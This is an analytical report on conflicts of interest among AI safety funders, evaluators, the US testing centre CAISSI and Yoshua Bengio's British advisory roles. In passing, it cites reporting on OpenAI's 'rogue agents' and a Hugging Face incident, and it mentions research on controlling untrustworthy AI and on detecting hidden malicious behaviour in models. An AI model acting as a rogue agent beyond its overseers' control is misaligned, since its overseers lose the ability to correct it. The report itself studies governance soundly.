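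Karnofsky's move to Carnegie also brought his conflict of interest closer to government. There he wrote about which AI abilities should trigger extra precautions. One questioner found the conflict more alarming if Karnofsky was influencing national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky gave three reasons why his wife, the company's president, wasn't planning to sell all her shares: the decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and selling them would not make him impartial because he would still be married to her.

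A sale would have greatly reduced the financial conflict, though he was right that it would not have removed the personal one. US law would have counted her shares as his own if he had been a federal official. The argument about voting rights has also weakened since the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a single special share, held by an entity the seven co-founders control, carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Each founder's ordinary shares carry only 1.6%, according to Financial Express.

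Karnofsky also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the expected value of the equity. A pause would almost certainly lower it, but it is less obvious that precautions that depend on a model's abilities would. Anthropic had already adopted a policy of that kind in 2023, so a law requiring one could have cost its competitors more than it cost Anthropic.

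In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff to help with its safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but he updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed it (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The job gave him a direct financial interest of his own. It also made his position easier to understand, because anyone who knows where he works will treat his views on AI policy as those of a company employee.

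*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, reports no evidence that Karnofsky's new job at Anthropic had affected the foundation's grants, but adds that "no mechanism exists to ensure it couldn't". This goes too far, because the foundation's policy would require an investigator whom Karnofsky had mentored to list him if his work at Anthropic overlapped with her grants, and the lawyers could then act. The real weakness is that an investigator might not think of a friend at Anthropic as a conflict when the grants go to groups that test Anthropic's models rather than to Anthropic itself.

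### Checking two figures from 2026

Later reports have repeated two figures from the same article: $336 million for the foundation's grants and $37.8 billion for the amount Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

The article describes the $336 million in one passage as the foundation's spending on AI safety research since 2017, and in another as its spending "across all causes since 2011". The second description is clearly wrong, because TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the foundation's total at about $7 billion since 2014. The article also says the founders' pledge is roughly seven times the foundation's giving, but the pledge of $37.8 billion is more than 112 times $336 million. A ratio of seven would fit total giving of $5.4 billion, so the writer probably mixed up two totals.

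The first description is also out of date. The foundation's own totals for AI safety in 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million. The $336 million may be an older total that the article repeated without giving its date.

The article made clear that the $37.8 billion was an estimate, and it was reasonable at the time. In January 2026, all seven founders announced that they would give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder. By May, NDTV reported that each stake was worth almost $8 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) revised this in October, in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, after the company's filing showed that each founder held about 240 million shares. The table applies the 80% to each estimate, and the last row multiplies the share counts in Financial Express by the offer price.

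| Date in 2026 | Source | One founder's stake ($ billion) | 80% of all seven stakes ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fortune | 3.7 | 21 |
| May | NDTV | almost 8 | 45 |
| Mid-year | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | 6.8 (implied) | 37.8 |
| October | Lichtenberg | 14 | 78 |
| 19 November | Financial Express | 20 | 113 |

The pledge was therefore worth about $150 billion when Anthropic listed, about three times the reported figure, based on the opening price of $111.50 reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Part of the difference comes from the rising share price, but the press had also underestimated how much the founders owned. NDTV reported less than 1% each, whereas 240 million shares is about 1.8% of the shares outstanding at the listing.

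Charities can't count on any of these sums. The pledges aren't legally binding and name no recipients. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders may have to wait up to 365 days to sell most of their shares. Other employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day, so their donations may arrive sooner.

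Donors sometimes keep control of the shares they give away. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Anthropic employees can even gain influence by giving. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company is issuing them special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity.

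### How the evaluators pay their staff

Some of this money is likely to reach evaluators, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. METR, one of the best known, has deliberately avoided relying on the foundation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but that METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free access to models.

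METR still depends on the companies in other ways. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse next time. It also competes with AI companies for researchers. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in an appeal for donations that fundraising limits its recruiting because the companies' pay has risen steeply. METR has also been careful not to overstate its role, describing its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asking people not to call them audits.

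Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, depends much more heavily on one funder. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Non-profits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year they receive it, so these figures may exaggerate the change. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million, more than 12 times its 2024 spending. Redwood could survive a bad year, but it would find it hard to replace Coefficient Giving.

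Epoch AI earns some of its money from clients, and its public list of them includes OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, METR and the British government's technology department. Epoch says it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies. Readers can use the list to check whether Epoch has worked for a company whose models it is comparing, but they can't tell from it whether the hope of another contract affected the comparison.

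A long list of funders can make an organisation look more independent than it is. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. But the Georgetown centre has received almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving, so the money from two of the four funders may come from the same donors.

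SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, has a closer connection to one of them, Anthropic. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and attends its board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its work, including its rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. This is some evidence against favouritism but can't rule it out, because nobody knows what scores a group without these ties would have given. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

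### From company shares to government advice

These ties can connect an AI company to an evaluator whose findings a government relies on. The company makes its founders, employees and investors rich, they give money to a foundation, and the foundation pays the evaluator. No law requires AI evaluators to be independent in the way that financial auditors must be.

The financial incentive gets weaker at each step between the company and the evaluator. Suppose a foundation provides 60% of an evaluator's $10 million budget and gets half its own money from donors' shares in Company A. If a damaging report halved the value of those shares and the foundation cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 15% of its budget (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or $1.5 million. If Company A instead paid the 60% directly and cancelled its contract over the report, the evaluator would lose $6 million. Funding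 through the foundation therefore partly protects the evaluator, but if the foundation funds most of the field, its cuts would also affect evaluators that had nothing to do with the report.

Personal ties can influence an evaluator's work even without a financial motive. A grantmaker with friends at Anthropic may have heard the company's explanation of a safety problem over dinner and found it convincing. She may then prefer applicants who see the problem the same way, even if nobody has asked her for a favour and she sincerely believes she is choosing the best application.

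The bias could also work against the AI industry. Many AI safety donors believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator might expect alarming results to please them more than reassuring ones. Donors with Anthropic shares might also welcome criticism of its competitors. One of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came from Redwood, and a co-founder of Redwood's main funder works for Anthropic. There is no sign that this connection affected the investigation, and OpenAI chose the investigators itself.

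Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview quoted by TNW, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." This is fair, since most of the foundation's money still comes from wealth made at Facebook. It will become less accurate if Anthropic's founders and employees give through the foundation. Some may well do so, because they know its staff and few other organisations could handle donations on that scale. Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation hired Berger's colleague Jacob Trefethen, and Berger said the two organisations compare notes.

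Governments already work with AI safety funders and the groups they fund. The US National Science Foundation formally partnered with Open Philanthropy on its $10.9 million AI safety programme, and the British technology department has consulted Epoch. An official who reads an evaluator's report can usually find out who funds the evaluator, but she has no way to learn whether the person who recommended the grant used to live with someone at the company whose model the evaluator tested.

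### Privacy and close networks in a small field

Close ties are common partly because the field is small. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide, many of them junior. Most people who can judge a proposal on controlling advanced AI have worked at an AI company or alongside people who do. If Open Philanthropy excluded everyone with a friend among the applicants, it might have to leave its decisions to people who couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one. It also argued in its policy that these connections give staff useful information. For example, a grantmaker who has worked with an applicant knows whether the applicant finishes projects.

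The disadvantage is that people outside the network have more trouble getting money. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that had unsuccessfully asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, said the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Rejected applicants often think the process was unfair, and the foundation may have had good reasons to turn him down. But he couldn't easily find another funder, and he couldn't learn whether the people who assessed his application had friends at competing projects.

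More funders would help, because an applicant who knew nobody at one foundation could try another. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, urges other donors to enter the field. But new foundations won't solve the problem if they hire from the same few dozen grantmakers or get their money from shares in the same two companies.

For most purposes, a foundation could disclose a romantic relationship without naming the couple. The grant page could include a sentence such as "An investigator had a close personal relationship with a senior employee of this organisation and took no part in the decision." Readers would learn that there was a conflict and how the foundation had handled it. If the organisation had only six employees, people might still guess the names. The foundation could then leave the sentence out and include the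 grant in an annual count of conflicts and recusals, compiled from lists its lawyers already keep.

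## Appointments and independence at the US government's AI testing centre

The US government also has its own evaluator, a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Taxpayers fund it, so its staff don't depend on a foundation for their pay. But critics have questioned its independence since its second month, first over its plans for research money, then over its leaders' beliefs and former employers, and most recently over its ties to the White House.

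### What the centre tests and who controls it

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, to help carry out his executive order on AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

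In 2024, before it was renamed, the institute planned to test advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. NIST's current web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes unclassified tests for much the same abilities, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in systems from rival countries. It works on these tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, and it helps companies write voluntary standards.

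Developers take part by choice, so the centre needs the goodwill of the companies it examines, even though they don't pay it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, and the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). xAI had signed an earlier agreement by March 2025, as Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported.

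The web page lists another duty that could conflict with testing, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If the centre found that an American model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a foreign government might cite the finding to justify a law the centre was supposed to oppose.

The centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The centre has never been independent of the administration in office as a court is.

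### The letter about research awards

In December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to pay outside groups for research. They included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

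House lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for its AI grants. They also worried that the money might go to organisations that didn't have to be open about their research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They expected NIST to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. A Wired story reposted by AIPressRoom reports that they also noted disagreement among experts about how to measure or even define AI safety. This disagreement makes open methods more important, because reviewers have no accepted test to compare a new one with.

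Much of the concern was about RAND, which had helped with the executive order that gave the institute its tasks. If RAND then received one of the institute's first awards without competition, it would have helped to create the work it was paid to do. That would be an institutional conflict of interest even if RAND was the best candidate.

One NIST spokesperson said that the agency would respond "through the appropriate channels". Another said that it was looking at ways to run a competition and had made no decisions, according to technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a Politico story. The spokesperson did not say whether NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November that they planned to work with RAND. On 19 December, five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards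 for testing AI models, but this did not settle who would get the money.

A competition would have let other groups apply, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the winner was independent. The institute would also have needed declarations of interests if the reviewers had close ties to an applicant, or if one foundation funded most of the applicants.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The next dispute was over the institute's head of AI safety. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. At OpenAI he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started the evaluation project that became METR.

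Before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano. They feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a related view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the department had rushed the hiring and kept it from staff until that day.

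The article relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It is good evidence that someone close to the agency was upset, but it only weakly supports the idea of a revolt because it didn't say how many people objected or whether the sources worked at NIST.

The government defended Christiano and his colleagues by citing their expertise. Raimondo called the new leaders "the best in their fields" in the Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and Locascio said their varied experience would give the institute a solid foundation. The department presented Christiano's work at OpenAI and on METR's predecessor as qualifications, but didn't mention who had paid for that work. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund METR's predecessor.

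Christiano's past jobs created a narrower problem than his critics described. If METR or the Alignment Research Center had applied for one of the institute's research awards within a year of his leaving that organisation, the impartiality regulation might have required him to stand aside from the decision. He could still have designed tests for AI models in general.

### Whether an outlook can disqualify an adviser

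The reported objections were about what Christiano believed and who held the same beliefs, not about shares or relatives. He had said on a podcast in 2023 that the chance of AI ending in "doom" was about even, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The impartiality regulation doesn't cover such beliefs, but they could still affect his work.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus. An examiner who expects a catastrophe and one who thinks the idea is absurd should both record a score of 60. But they might disagree about whether that score is dangerous, and about whether the centre should have spent its money on viruses or on another problem, such as software that treats job applicants unfairly. Christiano's job was to design tests and advise on how to reduce risks, so his beliefs could affect both judgements.

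Christiano didn't choose the institute's priorities alone. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Biden's order specifically called for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Someone who dismissed such risks would have been poorly suited to measuring them. Kaushik also sympathised with the NIST scientists, who were used to measuring well-understood things and now had to build tests for hypothetical dangers. He thought the Commerce Department's leaders had to keep appointments "true to science".

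The rest of the leadership team provided some balance. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to bring in views from civil society, and Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had consulted for the United Nations' human rights office, but neither was in charge of the tests.

A ban on effective altruists would also be hard to apply fairly. The movement has no official membership list, so an agency would have to infer a candidate's beliefs from his friends, donors and former employers. A candidate who kept quiet about his views would be accepted even if he agreed with someone rejected for explaining the same views on a podcast.

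Christiano's outlook was therefore a reason to check his work, but not to refuse him the job. Scientists who disagreed with him could have reviewed the tests before use, and the institute could have published its methods and results so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Evidence that he had hidden results he disliked would have been a much better reason to reject him, but VentureBeat reported none.

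### Directors and their former employers

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic, to direct the centre. It replaced him within days, apparently because he had worked at an AI company. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The official explanation for Burns's removal was vague. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Other reports link the removal to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to the company. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*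 cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked there.

Burns had a potential conflict of interest because he had recently left Anthropic. The impartiality regulation would probably have kept him out of matters involving the company for a time. If he still held Anthropic shares, section 208 would also have applied.

The problem became practical in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Fall took part in talks with the company's executives about restoring access. If Burns had led those talks, people would almost certainly have questioned his impartiality. But recusal might have been enough, since someone else could have handled Anthropic while he oversaw tests of models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

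If the reports are right, the administration was much stricter with Burns than with David Sacks, who received waivers to advise on AI while keeping stakes in hundreds of technology companies, even though conflict rules usually treat current investments as more serious than a past job. The dispute with Anthropic explains the difference better than those rules do, and some officials thought so at the time. Removing someone because he once worked for a company the president is fighting protects the centre from that company's influence, but the next director also learns from it what the White House expects.

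Fall, who had spent most of his career in government and universities, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) at the time that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

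### Reports that stopped and staff who report elsewhere

By then the White House had taken more control of the centre's work. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

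The order, signed on 2 June, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. There is a good argument for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the White House a letter asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible, because its findings helped other researchers and alerted businesses to unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

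OpenAI also lobbied to preserve the centre's power. It may value the centre's expertise, but it had an interest in keeping an evaluator it knew, because security agencies might be quicker to delay its products.

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which suggests his department agreed to at least some of this.

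In its own account on 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) cited two former government officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics feared that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

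The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science council, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement.

AP found no case in which an official had changed a result. It overstated the centre's silence when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and NIST has issued its guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. But if the centre may publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and not those of American ones, its reports will help American companies sell their products while giving customers little information about the risks.

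### Independence from companies, funders and politicians

An evaluator can be independent of AI companies, its funders or its political superiors, and each kind of independence needs different protections. The table applies this distinction to measures that the centre has used or its critics have asked for.

| Measure | AI companies | Private funders | Political superiors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay staff from the federal budget | Ends reliance on company money, but not on access to models | Ends reliance on grants | No protection, since politicians control the budget |
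| Hold open competitions for research awards | Little protection if companies fund the applicants | Little protection if one foundation funds most applicants | Makes it harder to reward a favourite |
| Keep out recent company employees | Reduces loyalty to former employers | No protection | No protection |
| Publish methods and results | Helps outsiders spot lenient tests | Helps outsiders spot slanted tests | Helps only if officials can't stop publication |

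Fall had not recently worked at an AI company when he was appointed director, but this did not prevent the White House from halting the centre's reports during his tenure. METR, by contrast, does not take orders from the president on what to publish, but it depends on donors and on companies that let it test their models.

One person can also threaten more than one kind of independence. In early 2025 Elon Musk was leading DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting campaign, which was targeting the institute. His company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute, according to Axios. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, so they were easy to dismiss. An employee who found a serious fault in xAI's model would have been criticising a company whose owner might be able to eliminate her job, and selling any shares she owned in AI companies would not have made that job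 safer. The institute escaped the cuts at the time, partly because Congress and much of the technology industry supported it.

Voters elect a president partly to set priorities, and he may reasonably want the centre to test for cyberattacks before anything else. Such political direction isn't in itself a conflict of interest, but it becomes a problem when officials influence what the tests find or hide an inconvenient result. The informal arrangement that AP described makes acceptable direction hard to tell from interference, because a spoken request may leave no record, whether it is to test one model first or to soften a report on another.

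## British advisers who hold several roles

The AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to the American testing centre, also pays for outside research and hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has chaired the report, advised the institute's grant programme and led a project that the programme funds. The government also hired Mila, a research institute in Quebec that he founded. It announced all of these arrangements, but it is unclear whether any official considered them together.

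### What advisers and departments must declare

Bengio chaired the report as a direct ministerial appointment, so a minister could choose him without an open competition. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees recruitment to most public boards, doesn't regulate these posts. The department that wants the adviser therefore also handles any declaration of interests he makes.

The interests of board members of public bodies are easier to check. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, publishes the outside posts of its board members and programme directors. In ARIA's *Register of interests* (2025), one director lists a seat on the board of Netflix. Another, Sarah Hunter, lists a consultancy, a trusteeship and a place on the advisory board of the political group Labour Together. Neither entry includes amounts of money.

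When a department buys something, a separate law, the Procurement Act 2023, requires it to look for conflicts of interest among the people who influence the purchase, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and record this in a conflicts assessment. If a conflict still gives a supplier an unfair advantage, the department must exclude that supplier. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a critical article about Bengio's roles, Peter Kahl (2026) notes that the assessment must also cover some situations that only look like a conflict.

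The department has to answer "Yes" on a public form to confirm that it has prepared the assessment, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment itself.

### The contract with Mila

The British government has twice hired Mila without competition to help produce the report. The first contract, for £200,000, appears in an August 2024 notice on Find Tender titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The government gave "technical reasons" for using Mila alone and named price as the award criterion, although there were no other bids.

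The second contract was worth £720,000. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced on 23 April 2025 that it planned to award the contract directly to Mila (*International Resource*, 2025). Mila would find, employ and pay the report's technical writers, designers and proofreaders. The department made the award on 19 May but could not sign until eight working days had passed (second *International Resource* notice, 2025). The contract was to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

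The department chose Mila mainly for its "unique relationship" with Bengio. As chair, he decided the report's final scope, picked the writers and senior advisers, and managed the drafting. Officials thought the writers had to answer to him, and argued that this was possible only by employing them through "Yoshua's organisation". They also cited Mila's expertise and its work on the two earlier editions.

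Bengio's tie to Mila was therefore both the reason for the contract and the source of the possible conflict. The practical argument for Mila is good, because it had experience of the work and the deadline was less than a year away. But the claim that no other organisation could have done the job is doubtful. A British university could have employed the writers under contracts that made them answer to Bengio, though this might have been slower.

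The £720,000 could have given Bengio an institutional interest even though it was not a payment to him, depending on his position at Mila and on how much of the money the institute kept for its own costs. In the April notice, the department called him Mila's director. By October 2025, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report, he was Mila's scientific adviser and the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he had founded.

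A good conflicts assessment would have covered whether Bengio suggested Mila or helped to settle the price. The department confirmed in the April notice that it had prepared an assessment, but outsiders don't know what it covered. Kahl reports that a minister in the House of Lords was later asked to publish it, or at least a summary. The minister replied that the act requires only confirmation that an assessment exists, and did not say whether a summary would follow.

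Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*, the notice for a much larger AI contract (£10.5 million before tax) that was also awarded without competition, gives the public the same one-word "Yes". The department therefore wasn't giving Bengio special treatment by keeping the assessment private. Confidentiality can protect personal details and commercial secrets, but the assessment matters more in a direct award than in an ordinary competition because there are no rival bidders who might notice a problem.

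### The chair's influence on the report

Mila's contract is only part of the report's possible conflict of interest. Governments read the report when they decide how seriously to take AI risks, and LawZero raises money to reduce those risks. If the report made the risks look more serious, LawZero might get grants more easily. That would give LawZero an institutional interest in the report's conclusions, even though Bengio may hold the same views about AI whether or not LawZero gets money.

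Other people can limit Bengio's influence on the report. More than 100 experts contributed to it, an expert panel advised on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. These checks are better at preventing factual errors than a slanted choice of topics, because Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on scope. The October 2025 press release did list his positions at LawZero and Mila beside his comments. The public record does not show whether he ever recused himself from working on a passage about research like LawZero's.

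### The grant to LawZero

In July 2025 the government named Bengio to the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs. The project funds research into making AI systems do what people intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* still listed him on the board in February 2026.

That month the institute announced the first 60 grants, including one for LawZero. The money comes from governments, philanthropies and AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

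LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue its own goals. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes LawZero as "founded by Yoshua Bengio", so anyone who knew he was on the advisory board could see the connection.

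In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what role the board had in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, what recusal arrangements applied in the first round, and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl's summary of the written answer, LawZero was to get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and the money went to the organisation, not to Bengio. The government also stated that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

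The answer shows that Bengio did not vote on his own organisation's grant as a member of the board, and that the grant was within the programme's published limit of £1 million. It was probably above average, because even if the programme had spent all £27 million on the first 60 projects, the average would have been £450,000, and a second round was planned. But grants vary with project size, so this is not evidence of favouritism.

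The government did not answer the questions about declarations and recusals. Bengio may have declared LawZero and left the room whenever it came up. Or he may have had no reason to leave, if the board never discussed anything that affected LawZero. Kahl does not treat the government's silence as proof that nobody made a declaration.

| Bengio's role | Dates | What is public about conflicts |
|---|---|---|
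| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | 2024 to at least 31 March 2026 | His posts at Mila and LawZero |
| Founder of Mila | £200,000 contract, announced August 2024; £720,000 contract, June 2025 to March 2026 | For the second contract, confirmation that an assessment exists |
| Alignment Project adviser | Named July 2025, still listed February 2026 | The board does not choose grants |
| Leader of a LawZero project | Grant announced February 2026, for 21 months | The amount and purpose of the grant |

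### Choosing recipients and shaping priorities

An adviser can help his own organisation without seeing its application. Suppose a fund has £9 million to divide equally among three research topics, and an adviser persuades it to replace one of them with the topic his laboratory studies. Only four groups, including his, work on that topic. Independent reviewers then divide its £3 million equally among them, so his laboratory gets £750,000. If the fund had kept the original topic, it would have given his laboratory nothing. Recusal from choosing the recipients would have made no difference, because he took no part in that decision.

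The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. Institute staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The institute did not name the reviewers in its announcement.

Priorities still affect such a process, because "relevance" was one of the shortlisting criteria and reviewers can judge relevance only against some idea of the programme's purpose. Kahl quotes a government description saying that the advisers "guide the direction and research focus", and Computer Weekly described the project as led by the board. Both descriptions are compatible with the minister's answer, because a board can steer a programme without picking any of the winners.

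The institute published its first call for proposals on the day the government announced the board, so it is unclear whether Bengio influenced the priorities that LawZero's application had to meet. He might have done so only if officials consulted the future advisers while drafting the call. The government has not said whether they did.

The second round could be a harder case because the advisers had time beforehand to discuss what the programme should fund next. The institute planned to open that round in summer 2026, about a year after the board began work. If LawZero applied again, it would help to know which of those discussions Bengio had joined.

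The people best able to spot a gap in alignment research often want to fill it themselves, so excluding advisers who seek grants would be a mistake. A programme could instead publish its advisers' suggestions before each funding call, so that outsiders could see who had proposed a topic and whether their organisation later won money for it. This would be more useful than a list of recusals because it covers the stage at which the advisers have influence.

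### Kahl's argument about roles that interact

Kahl argues that several institutions can each follow their own rules and still miss a conflict. A department assesses a contract, a grant panel assesses applications, and a minister appointing a chair considers whether the person is suitable. Each may make a sound decision without asking how the adviser's roles affect one another. He writes that these are "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist."

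Three of Bengio's roles involve the AI Security Institute, which hosts the report's secretariat, runs the programme he advises and manages LawZero's grant. An official who had worked closely with him on the report might find it awkward to criticise LawZero's budget. Separate teams may have handled these tasks, and there is no evidence that anyone felt such pressure. But someone reviewing only the grant competition might not consider this possibility.

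According to Kahl, Bengio also chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, one of the Alignment Project's backers. He was therefore advising both the programme and one of its funders while an organisation he founded received money from the programme. It is unclear whether the Canadian institute had any say over the first grants, so this tie may have had no practical effect.

Bengio also sits on a European Union scientific panel and co-chairs a United Nations one. Kahl asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the work it is assigning. For the Alignment Project, this might mean a one-page note on whether LawZero could benefit from the board's advice and what officials would do about it. Kahl doesn't want a global authority to approve experts' appointments, nor does he expect a British department to audit other countries' choices.

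Kahl's second argument, which he calls more speculative, is that one appointment can lead to another. When Britain chose Bengio to chair the report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board as a credential. Several governments may have independently decided that he was the best person, or later ones may have relied on earlier choices. Kahl concedes that outsiders can't tell which happened. Even if governments copied one another, that would mainly be a reason to seek a wider range of advisers, not evidence that Bengio had a conflict of interest.

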